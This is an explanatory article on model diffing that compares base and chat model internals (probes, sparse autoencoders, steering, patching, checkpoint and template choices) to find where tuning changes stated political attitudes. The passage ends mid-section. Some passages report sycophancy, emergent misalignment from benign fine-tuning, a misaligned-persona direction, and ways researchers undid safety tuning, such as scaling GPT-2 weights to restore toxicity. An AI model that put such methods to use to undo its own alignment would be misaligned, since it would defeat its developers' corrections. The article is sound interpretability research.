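# Comparing base and chat model internals to locate where stated attitudes change

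## What could change inside a model when its stated attitudes change

Developers build a chat model by training a base model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, then training it further to answer questions as an assistant. The two versions often state different attitudes when asked about politics, social groups or the asker's own opinions. Anyone with both sets of weights can run the same prompt through each model and compare the numbers each computes along the way. Researchers call this model diffing, which *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) defines as the study of the mechanistic changes that fine-tuning introduces. For attitudes, the aim is to find where in the network the change arises.

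In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) prompted the base and chat versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B with "Abortion access in America should be...". The base model continued with "a right, not a privilege" and went on to the share of US counties that lack an abortion provider. The chat version called the subject "a complex and sensitive topic" and began listing arguments for and against. The base model did not always take the progressive side, and it completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". It argued for different sides on different prompts, while the chat version avoided taking a side.

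Tuning could have produced this difference in several ways. It could have changed the features that carry a partisan attitude. It could have left them in place and active but stopped them from affecting the output. Or the features may be unchanged, but the chat model no longer activates them on a sentence about abortion.

### From base model to chat model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. During pre-training, its developers adjust the weights, which are billions of numbers, so that the token that comes next in each document gets a higher probability. Good prediction depends on who is writing, because an op-ed for abortion rights continues differently from an encyclopaedia entry. This training therefore rewards a partisan continuation of a partisan-sounding sentence. *The Persona Selection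 Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the base model to an author who has to work out the psychology of every character.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example dialogues with good answers. Preference optimization often follows. Its common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes a prompt w, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and lowers the loss

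−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|w) / π₀(y⁺|w)] − β log [π(y⁻|w) / π₀(y⁻|w)] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model, compared with the frozen copy, raises the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one. Developers may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

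If the preferred response y⁺ lists both sides of the abortion debate and the rejected response y⁻ argues for one, DPO pushes the model towards balanced answers. The formula depends only on the probabilities of the responses, so different weight changes can satisfy it, and models with quite different internals can give the same neutral answer.

### Activations and what researchers do with them

The numbers a model computes between input and output are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, most comparisons look at the residual stream: one vector per token, 4,096 numbers long in Llama 3.1 8B, which passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector x and adds the result back to it:

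new x = x + Att(x) + MLP(x + Att(x))

The attention part (Att) of each layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token position separately. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so what layer 5 adds is still available at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it.

A direction is a vector d in this space along which some property varies, so that the product d·x gives a score for the property. Researchers often find a direction by training a probe. They collect activations on texts with known labels, such as tweets by Democratic and Republican politicians, and fit a linear predictor of the label. The predictor's weights are the direction. Forward transfer means applying a probe trained on the base model to the chat model, and backward transfer means the reverse. A probe that predicts the label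 accurately shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that finds directions without labeled data. It learns a large dictionary of vectors dᵢ, called latents, and approximates each activation as x ≈ b + Σ zᵢdᵢ, where b is a constant vector and only a few of the strengths zᵢ are nonzero. Researchers call a latent a feature when the texts that activate it share a recognizable theme, such as attacks on a particular politician.

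Steering and patching both change a model's activations directly. To steer, a researcher adds αd to the residual stream while the model generates text, where α sets the strength, and checks whether the output changes. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. Du, Li and colleagues (2025, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*) recorded activations on a true statement such as "The city of Paris is in France", ran the model again on a false one about Seattle, and swapped in the recorded vectors one layer and one token at a time. If a swap changed the model's answer from false to true, that position carried the relevant knowledge. They also patched between base and chat models, which is the version of the test most relevant to attitudes.

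### Where the change could sit

In the rewriting account, tuning alters the features that carry an attitude or creates new ones. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) offers a partial example. It finds only a weak direction for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever answer the user suggests, in most base models. Tuning made the direction three to five times stronger and changed its orientation. The Qwen base model was an exception.

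On the downstream gating account, the attitude features remain active, but later computation stops them from shaping the output. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) observed something similar in small models they built. One model could count how often a certain letter occurs in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count another letter. In the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same number, so the model could keep its old counter and add a constant at the end. Jain and colleagues call this kind of added step a wrapper. Across their experiments, a linear probe could still recover the old answer from inside the tuned model, and removing a few weights or neurons often restored the old behaviour.

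With upstream change the features also survive, but the chat model no longer activates them on the same inputs. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found this when using DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model, less toxic. They located vectors in the MLP layers that promote abusive words when active. DPO left those vectors almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to their old values, but they became less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift that moved the residual stream out of the region that triggers them. Lee and colleagues suspect that this differs from Jain and colleagues' localized wrappers because of the training objective, since DPO penalizes departures from a frozen copy of the original model and ordinary fine-tuning does not.

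A feature can also keep its direction and change only in strength. A prompt that strongly activated a partisan feature in the base model may activate it too weakly in the chat model to change the text's slant. Such changes are common and can be mistaken for new features. When Dumas and colleagues trained a shared dictionary on a base and a chat model, most of the latents that had looked exclusive to the chat model existed in both at different strengths.

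Whether a case looks like downstream gating or upstream change depends on the layer where one measures. Suppose that layer 25 cancels the attitude. The activations at layer 18 still carry it, which looks like downstream gating, but by layer 30 it is gone, which looks like upstream change. A claim about gating therefore needs to specify the layer.

### A toy model

This toy model uses invented numbers and is simpler than any real network. The activation at one middle layer has two coordinates, a and b. In the base model, a is the attitude coordinate. It equals +2 on a sentence that invites progressive advocacy and −2 on one that invites conservative advocacy, while b stays at 0. The later layers multiply a by a gate g, which is 1 in the base model, and y = g·a is the slant of the text. The model argues for one side if y is above 0.5 or below −0.5, and otherwise lists both sides. For example,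 a sentence about abortion that invites progressive advocacy gives a = 2 and y = 2, so the base model argues for the progressive side.

Tuning could produce a neutral chat model in several ways. Under rewriting, the chat model no longer uses a, and its later layers take the slant from b instead, so y = g·b. Ordinary political prompts leave b at 0, though a request to write as a partisan could set it to 2 or −2. Under downstream gating, a is still 2, but g has fallen to 0. Under upstream change, g is still 1, but the abortion sentence now gives a = 0. In the weakened version, a has shrunk to 0.4. The last version combines upstream change with a closed gate (g = 0).

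The base probe in this toy example predicts "progressive" when a is positive and "conservative" when a is negative, and picks at random when a is 0. The steering test adds 2 to a. Patching copies both coordinates from one model into the other, and the receiving model's later layers then compute from the copied values. The table shows results for the abortion sentence, except for probe accuracy, which covers both kinds of sentences.

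| How tuning made the chat model neutral | Slant without intervention | Accuracy of the base probe | Activity of the old feature (a) | Slant after steering along a | Slant after patching base into chat | Slant after patching chat into base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Downstream gating | 0 | 100% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Upstream change | 0 | 50% | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
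| Same direction, weaker | 0.4 | 100% | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Upstream change plus closed gate | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gating is distinctive because the probe still works but every push on the chat model fails. As the last column confirms, the chat model's activation produces advocacy when placed in the base model, because the activation still carries the attitude and only the chat model's later layers suppress it. With upstream change, the probe fails and the feature is inactive, but one push along the old direction fully restores the slant.

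The first and last rows are identical, so no test that starts from the base model's direction can distinguish a rewritten chat model from one in which the old feature is silent and the gate behind it is closed. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look for a direction in the chat model itself. Adding 2 to b gives a slant of 2 under rewriting and 0 in the combined case. This problem arises in practice, because Tam's political features were silent in the chat model and pushing on individual ones no longer made its text partisan.

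Real measurements are also less clean than the table. A sparse autoencoder keeps only the strongest latents on each token, so an activity of 0.4 can show up as 0, and weakening then looks like upstream change. Failed steering is ambiguous too. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes a misaligned-persona direction that is readable in a base model, but steering the model along it mostly made the text incoherent. The paper describes this as a gap between representation and expression and does not infer a localized gating circuit from it.

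### Why outputs alone cannot decide

Every row of the table has a slant between −0.5 and 0.5, so all of these chat models list both sides. Testing more political prompts of the same sort would produce more neutral answers, which would not distinguish the models. Unusual prompts would not distinguish them either, because a role-play request that brings the advocacy back may have raised a, opened g or set b, and the text would read the same in each case.

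The closest thing to a demonstration on real attitudes comes from a study of refusals. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. When a model declined to answer, they looked at the probabilities it gave the permitted answers and compared them with how people in that country had answered. On the 29 most sensitive questions, these withheld answers were closer to the survey average than the answers the models gave, scoring 0.718 against 0.690 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Eleven of the questions fitted a pattern of suppression, with frequent refusals but otherwise accurate answers. On nine others, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily but inaccurately.

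Zahraei and colleagues note that one cannot distinguish suppression from bias in a model's encoding by scoring only its outputs, and that the two need different remedies. Asking how an average citizen would respond brought out some of the suppressed answers, but they expect only new training data to help with the biased ones. The average gap they found is small, and it did not hold on a wider set of 222 questions. The probabilities also come from the model's last layer, so they show that an accurate answer had formed by then but reveal little about earlier layers.

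### How easily the old attitude comes back

Which kind of change occurred matters most to someone who wants the chat model to stay as it is. In the toy model, an upstream change leaves everything after the middle layer able to produce advocacy, so any context that sets a to 2 again will fully restore the old advocacy. Under gating, further tuning has to restore only one number, g. Rewriting is harder to undo, since the network would have to learn both to write a and to use it. A rewritten model can still become partisan, though, because a push on b produces partisanship just as well.

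Lee and colleagues showed that a small upstream change may be enough to undo the effect of tuning. In their tuned GPT-2, they took the weights that control when seven of the toxic vectors switch on and multiplied them by ten. The toxicity score, which DPO had lowered from 0.453 to 0.208, rose to 0.458, and the model did not get worse at predicting text in general. Jain and colleagues found that a few steps of further training on related data revived wrapped abilities in their small models.

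Ji, Wang and colleagues give a more general argument in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024). They treat a language model as a compressor of its training data and derive, under simplifying assumptions, that a small disturbance worsens the compression of each dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Pre-training data outweighs alignment data by orders of magnitude, so further fine-tuning damages the alignment far more than what the model learned in pre-training. They call this elasticity, by analogy with two springs of unequal stiffness under the same force. In their experiments, the tuned behaviour declined fast at first and then levelled off near the pre-training distribution. However, the theory does not refer to layers or features, and it would hold under either gating or upstream change.

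Stated attitudes can shift after training on material that looks harmless. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports fine-tuning models on examples that all showed good behavior in their own domain. The rate of misaligned answers on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a Qwen chat model trained to support certain sports teams changed its ratings of political statements, for no clear reason. These results show that stated attitudes are easy to change, but not that the base model's old attitude returned. Testing that would require comparing the new answers, and the activations behind them, with the base model's.

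Context can produce some of the same changes without any training. Marks and colleagues report that, without chat formatting, chat models continue text much as base models do. Given an unformatted request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as if it were part of a data file. Some tuned behaviour remained, however, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when unformatted text began a recipe for anthrax. If a political voice returns when the chat formatting is removed, complete rewriting is unlikely. Upstream change and gating both remain possible, since the formatting could suppress the feature or close the gate.

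### Where the expectation of shallow change came from

Many researchers expected to find the base model's attitudes intact under the chat model, partly because of a popular drawing. Lambert traces it in *What's With the Shoggoths?* to December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, when a Twitter user drew the base model GPT-3 as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and its tuned version as the same monster holding up a small smiling mask. Three months earlier, the essay *Simulators* had argued that a base model has no identity of its own and only generates characters. Lambert ends by asking whether post-training conceals a stable agent, selects among latent personas or constructs a new one. These options correspond loosely to gating, upstream change and rewriting.

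The superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed by Zhou, Liu and colleagues in *LIMA* (2023), holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 chosen examples, and human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. But *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that style stops improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that superficial changes were enough for safety and for removing toxicity, but fell short on mathematics and truthfulness. A political stance seems closer to safety and toxicity than to mathematics and truthfulness, which is some reason to expect shallow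 change there.

Part of the dispute was about words, since nobody had defined "knowledge" or "formats". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on T when it has access to θ

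Under the hypothesis, this length is small for many hard tasks once a pre-trained model is available. The tasks tested were mathematics, translation and instruction following, and on some of them a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) frames the question as whether post-training makes behaviours already within reach more likely or adds new ones. Both versions measure how far tuning moved the model, but not where inside the model the change happened. In the toy model, for example, closing the gate and silencing the feature each change a single number.

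## Choosing the models, prompts and token positions

Comparing activations can explain a difference in stated attitudes only if that difference exists and both the models and their input texts are comparable. The later methods can't show whether these conditions hold, because a probe or a dictionary will find differences between almost any two sets of vectors.

### Showing that the stated attitude differs

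In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues put policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of US voters, to the base and instruct versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models had to answer "Support" or "Oppose". Each version answered every question ten times, five with the options in that order and five with the order reversed, and the researchers kept its most common answer. To score these answers, they used principal component analysis to find the axis along which the human respondents' answers vary most. On the 2022 survey's axis, Strong Democrats average −3.06 and Strong Republicans about +4.2.

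The Falcon and Qwen base models scored within about a point of voters who lean to neither party, while Llama's scored −1.73, between the Weak and Strong Democrats. All three instruct versions scored around −2.75. Tuning moved Qwen 3.4 points to the left, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. On the 2024 survey the shifts were 3.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points.

Aldahoul and colleagues also tried Mistral Nemo but excluded it. Its base version chose whichever option came first, "Support" or "Oppose", on every question. Averaging over the two orders would have produced an even split on every question and made the model look perfectly moderate. The other three base models gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time, so position alone does not explain their scores. Their answers were still a near-even mix of liberal and conservative positions, at least as inconsistent as the median voter's. Moderate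 views would produce that mix, but so would sensitivity to incidental wording.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found more continuity between the base and tuned versions of OLMo 3 7B, whose developers publish its training data and intermediate checkpoints. They used 239 statements from European voting-advice tools, each in 72 wordings, and sampled 30 answers to every wording. They scored the model's stance on eight policy issues from −1 to 1, where 0 means it takes each side equally often. The base model leaned in the same direction as the tuned checkpoints, but more weakly, and on two issues its lean was not statistically significant.

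A weak score can come from a weak attitude or from trouble with the prompt format. Ceron and colleagues attribute base models' weak scores to an inability to follow instructions. Suppose a model holds a stance s, follows the instructions on a fraction f of prompts, and agrees or disagrees at random on the rest. Its measured stance is then f·s. With s = 0.8, a base model that follows the instructions on a quarter of the prompts scores 0.2, and a chat model that follows them on every prompt scores 0.8. The attitude is the same in both, so there are no strengthened attitude features to find.

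### Forced choices and open-ended stems

Base models are hard to question because a questionnaire is, to them, one more document to continue. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models and measured what they call A-bias:

A-bias = P(the model picks "A") − 1/k

Here k is the number of options, and the probability is averaged over the possible orders of the options. A model that responds only to the content of the options scores 0. Every model had a substantial A-bias, which was strongest in models of a few billion parameters or fewer. With this bias averaged out, the base models' answers were close to uniform whatever the question.

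Newer base models have the same problem. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found that the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B picked the first option on at least 94.9% of survey questions. They concluded that such outputs cannot count as value preferences and did not score the base models. Averaging over option orders would not have helped, because it cancels position bias without recovering any attitude the bias has masked.

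An open-ended stem avoids the problem. With a prompt like "Abortion access in America should be", the kind Tam used, the model only has to continue the text, which is what pre-training prepares it to do. The drawback is that researchers then have to classify the continuations, usually with another language model, and decide how to handle those where the base model produces something like a news report instead.

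The prompt format also affects which change a researcher will try to explain. Tuning made Llama 3.1 8B neutral on Tam's stems, but it moved the larger Llama to the left on Aldahoul and colleagues' forced choices. Both may be true of the same model, because a forced choice doesn't allow a neutral answer. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they chose one of these on 48.2% to 100% of the questions about their stated preferences. A researcher who starts from forced choices will therefore look for a leftward shift, while one who starts from stems will look for whatever stopped the model from advocating a position. The two changes could occur in different layers and have different causes.

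There is no agreed way to convert answers from one format to the other. *GYROval* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds conflicting results even on which direction forced choice shifts the answers. Agree/disagree scales also tend to produce agreement whatever the statement says, so *Framing the Narrative* (2026) adds open-text answers as a check.

Rewording a question can change a tuned model's answer too. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, screened 15 instruction-tuned models for consistency across wordings before interpreting their politics, and only six passed at least half of the tests. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, studied arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, where a model keeps giving the same answer. Only about a quarter of these preferences persisted when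 the researchers set the same question in everyday scenarios. Political attitudes may be more stable than these arbitrary preferences, but a preference tied to one phrasing is a poor target for an internal search.

Researchers can also fix the continuations in advance and compare their probabilities, which works in both models and needs no classifier. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) does this with a user's message saying that a coin flip will decide between a harmless and a harmful request. The message breaks off just before the result, and Nguyen reads the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Each pair of tasks appears in four versions, which swap the order of the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to the harmless one, so any general bias towards the word "heads" cancels out across the four. The base models' harmless scores stayed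 near zero, apart from a mild lean in the largest Qwen, while most of the tuned models favoured the harmless outcome.

### Which checkpoints to compare

Comparing a base model with the finished chat model shows the combined effect of all post-training stages. Adding intermediate checkpoints, saved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference optimization, shows which stage changed the stated attitude and leaves fewer weight changes to search through.

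In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran their own training on four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models and tested them repeatedly during it. They asked 550 open-ended questions on 11 topics, adding "Response:" for base models, and had GPT-4o label each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. SFT changed the answers early, in a direction that depended on the data. On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction set, raised the probability of support by 0.15 and barely changed neutrality. These shifts matched the slants of the datasets, as 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

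Preference optimization on two standard datasets then changed stances little. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, which slightly understates it, since one method (SimPO, a relative of DPO) raised support on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the small effect to the datasets, where preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in style and rarely in stance. To test this, they built 9,453 prompts with one supportive and one opposing answer each. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that penalizes departures from the SFT model, still changed stances very little.

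Sometimes the stage to examine comes after SFT. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the coin-flip bias Nguyen measured stayed flat through SFT and jumped at DPO. The bias never appeared in OLMo 3 32B Think, the reasoning version, which goes through the same sequence of stages but uses DPO data that rank the quality of reasoning instead of chat answers. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' explanation that preference training moves an attitude when the paired responses differ on it. In 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only SFT behaved much like the production models on safety tests, but warned against assuming the same of other model families.

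Liu and colleagues tested more systematically how data and training stages combine. From US opinion surveys they took questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers. They built training sets in which one group's answers made up 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, and trained base models along five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by GRPO (a reinforcement-learning method that ranks several sampled answers against each other), and SFT followed by both in either order. Their agreement score is

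Agr = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ count the questions on which the model gives the first and the second group's majority answer.

Every training path amplified the imbalance on rephrased training questions, leaving the agreement score further from 0.5 than the training mixture was. Paths that ended in GRPO amplified it least. On questions outside the training data, the models shifted in the same direction but by less, and the shift levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture removed existing preferences, while DPO on a balanced mixture left them mostly in place.

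The most useful result for internal comparisons concerns models that state the same attitude but acquired it in different ways. Liu and colleagues tried to push each model towards the other group and measured the flip rate, the share of its answers that switched. The table gives the flip rates for versions of Llama 3.1 8B that all favoured Democratic answers after two stages of training.

| Preference after the first stage | Prompt cites a source for the other side | Prompt orders the other answer | Steering | Shrinking the last stage's weight update | Further fine-tuning |
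|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Democratic | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Republican | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Steering flipped 30% of the answers in models that had been neutral after SFT but only 8% in models that had been Democratic throughout. A weak response to steering may therefore be due to the order of training as much as to a closed gate, and researchers need to know a checkpoint's training history to interpret that response. The 0.59 is less surprising, because shrinking the last update moves the weights back towards those of a model that gave Republican answers.

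Because the base models were unusable, Liu and colleagues began every training path with SFT, which teaches the answer format. They mostly used a balanced mix of opinions in the early stages, which would also shift any political lean inherited from pre-training towards the middle. Others can use the same approach, but teaching the format on questions with no political content would be safer.

For most purposes the OLMo 3 family is the best choice, since its base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints are all public. Its training data are public too, and can help researchers decide which checkpoints to compare. Ceron and colleagues found 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the main pre-training corpus, compared with 6.28 in the SFT data and 4.46 in the DPO data. With other families, it is easy to mistake a separate model for an intermediate checkpoint. Du and colleagues compared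 Llama 3.1 8B and Meta's Instruct version with Tulu 3 SFT, which starts from the same base but uses another developer's data. Researchers can use Tulu 3 SFT to study what supervised fine-tuning does to Llama, but it is not an earlier stage of Meta's Instruct model.

### The chat template and the last token

Chat models take their input in a template that uses special tokens to mark who is speaking. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) calls these template tokens. In Google's Gemma models, they include markers for the start and end of a turn and the names of the two roles. After the user's message, the template closes the user's turn and opens the assistant's.

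Researchers often read activations at the last token of the prompt, which can be misleading when only the chat model's prompt is wrapped in a template. If both models are given the stem "Abortion access in America should be", the last token is "be" for the base model but part of the marker that opens the assistant's turn for the chat model. The comparison is then between a word and a piece of formatting, and a probe could tell the two models apart perfectly from that alone, even if their attitudes were the same.

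Moving back to "be" in both models solves only part of the problem. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that an activation depends on its own token and the tokens before it. The markers that close the user's turn therefore cannot affect the activation at "be", but any text before the stem can, including the preamble with the date that Llama's template inserts.

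One solution is to give both models identical plain text. The tokens are then identical too if the models share a tokenizer, as the pairs in the sycophancy study do. Du and colleagues did this, putting four solved examples before each statement so that even the base model would answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". Solved examples are riskier for attitudes, because a political answer in the examples may influence the model's next answer. Plain text can also remove the behaviour under study, which may depend on the chat formatting. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found a related effect inside Gemma 2 9B. The base and tuned versions had similar activations at every depth on web text, but diverged in the later layers on prompts that gave instructions.

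Using the chat template in both models keeps every token aligned and the chat model in its usual setting, but the base model may not be trained to handle it. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B-Base has the same template as its chat model, while Qwen3-1.7B has different templates for its two versions and Seed-OSS-36B-Base has none. Even a base model that has a template may not have learned its markers. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) reports that in Nemotron-LD-8B-Base, a diffusion language model, the vectors for the two chat markers are exactly zero because only the instruct stage trains them. It is therefore worth checking these vectors before using a template in a base model.

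The remaining option is to use the template only in the chat model and compare the two models at content tokens, the words they have in common. Nguyen's version of this leaves the user's turn open by deleting the marker that would close it, so the prompt ends on the same word with or without the template. The cost is that the contexts now differ. Let b be the base model's activation at "be" on plain text, c the chat model's on plain text, and c′ the chat model's inside the template. Then

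c′ − b = (c − b) + (c′ − c)

The first bracket is the effect of tuning on identical text, and the second is the effect of the template on fixed weights. A study that reports only c′ − b combines the two effects. Measuring c as well separates them and requires only one more run per prompt. However, it cannot show how the template would have affected the base model. A large second bracket therefore does not mean that tuning was irrelevant, because the model may have learned to react to the markers during tuning.

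Researchers have not settled on which content token to read. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites some evidence for averaging over several tokens and some for using the last token of the user's message. A more direct approach is to find where the two models' predictions differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) feeds one model's response to both models, finds the "fork tokens" where their next-token predictions differ most, and samples short continuations from each model there. Its examples include differences in heading styles and in dollar signs around formulas, so the largest difference may be unrelated to attitudes.

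### A specification for one attitude

Suppose the attitude is support for legal access to abortion, and the models are the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B Instruct. The numbers below are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

The prompts are 40 pairs of stems. In each pair, one stem is about access ("Abortion access in America should be") and the other about bans ("Abortion bans in America should be"). Each checkpoint generates 30 continuations of every stem. A language model labels the continuations as favouring access, opposing it or neutral, and a person checks 100 of the labels. The report gives the slant (the share in favour minus the share against) separately from the neutral share, since tuning may change either one alone.

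The study also needs a score at the exact token where it will read activations. At "be", compare the probabilities of "protected" and "restricted", after checking that each is a single token:

m = ½ [log P(protected | access) − log P(restricted | access)] + ½ [log P(restricted | bans) − log P(protected | bans)]

A positive m indicates a leaning towards access. If a checkpoint merely gives the word "protected" a higher probability, the first bracket rises and the second falls by the same amount, so m doesn't change, as in Nguyen's coin flips. It also helps to record the total probability of the two words, because a chat model that becomes neutral may shift probability to other words, such as the start of "a complex question", without changing m.

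The comparison is worth continuing only if the base and final checkpoints differ in slant, neutral share or m by more than the variation between stems. Thirty continuations of one stem are not independent, so the uncertainty should be calculated by resampling whole pairs of stems. The test also needs to be repeated on a second set of wordings before looking at any activations.

| Input | Checkpoints | Token to read | What the comparison measures |
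|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stem | All four | "be" | Effect of each training stage on identical text |
| Stem in an open user turn | SFT, DPO, final | "be" | Effect of the template, against the plain stem |
| Stem in a full template | SFT, DPO, final | Last template token | Differences between stages where the reply begins |
| Plain stem on a neutral subject ("The kitchen walls should be") | All four | "be" | Change unrelated to politics |

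A controlled comparison involves keeping the system prompt fixed, leaving out any date, and comparing the stem's token numbers across conditions, since a marker before the first word can change how the tokenizer splits that word. Tuning shifts activations somewhat on any text, so the neutral stems provide a baseline. Only a shift beyond that baseline is a candidate for explaining the attitude.

If the base and final checkpoints differ on the plain stem, the rest of the study can use plain text, which is the cleanest case. If they differ only with the chat template applied, probes and patches on plain text will miss the change, and the main comparison becomes the one between the open user turn and the plain stem.

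## Transferring probes between base and chat models

After confirming that two models state different attitudes on matched prompts, a researcher can start with the internal comparison that takes the least work, which is to train a probe on the base model and apply it unchanged to the chat model. In the toy model, the base probe kept working under downstream gating but fell to chance under rewriting and upstream change. Results from real models are harder to interpret because a probe can fail even when the attitude's direction survives, or succeed by detecting something other than the attitude.

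### Training on one model and testing on the other

The researcher runs a set of labelled texts through both models and stores each model's activation at the same layer and token. For a label with two values, the simplest probe is the difference of means:

d = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation over texts with the label, such as those favouring abortion access, and μ₋ is the average over the other texts. The probe scores a new activation x as d·x and predicts the label if the score is above the midpoint c = ½ d·(μ₊ + μ₋).

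A numerical label, such as the share of women a model attributes to an occupation, calls for regression. The usual choice is ridge regression:

w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy

Each row of A is the activation for one text, y lists the labels, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Because an activation has thousands of coordinates and a study may have only a few hundred texts, weights fitted without the penalty could match every training label and still fail to predict the labels of new texts.

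Forward transfer applies the base model's probe, including its threshold and any rescaling of the coordinates, to the chat model's activations. The result is hard to interpret without a comparison to a probe trained on the chat model's activations for the same texts. For example, the base probe might classify 70% of the chat model's activations correctly. If the chat model's own probe reaches 71%, the transfer lost almost nothing, and the chat model separates these texts poorly at that layer. If its own probe reaches 95%, the chat model's activations still contain the information, but the base probe no longer detects it reliably.

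Accuracy depends on the threshold. Many studies therefore report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the label scores higher than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means a perfect ranking. For numerical labels, studies usually report the correlation between predicted and actual values.

Researchers also compute the cosine between the two models' directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Finally, they steer the chat model with the base direction, either adding a multiple of it or removing it from the activation:

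x ← x − d̂(d̂·x) (ablation)

where d̂ is d scaled to length one. Addition tests whether the direction can produce a behaviour, and ablation whether the behaviour depends on it.

The prompt format should stay the same throughout the comparison. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that instructions in the prompt change the direction a truth probe learns. Probes trained on arithmetic statements worked better on factual ones when the prompt asked the model to judge whether a statement was true. If only the chat model's prompts contain such an instruction, the instruction's effect will look like an effect of tuning.

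### Truthfulness and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B

Du and colleagues ran the full procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's Instruct version and Tulu 3 SFT. For truthfulness, they used six sets of true and false statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and animals. They trained a difference-of-means probe on five sets and tested it on the sixth.

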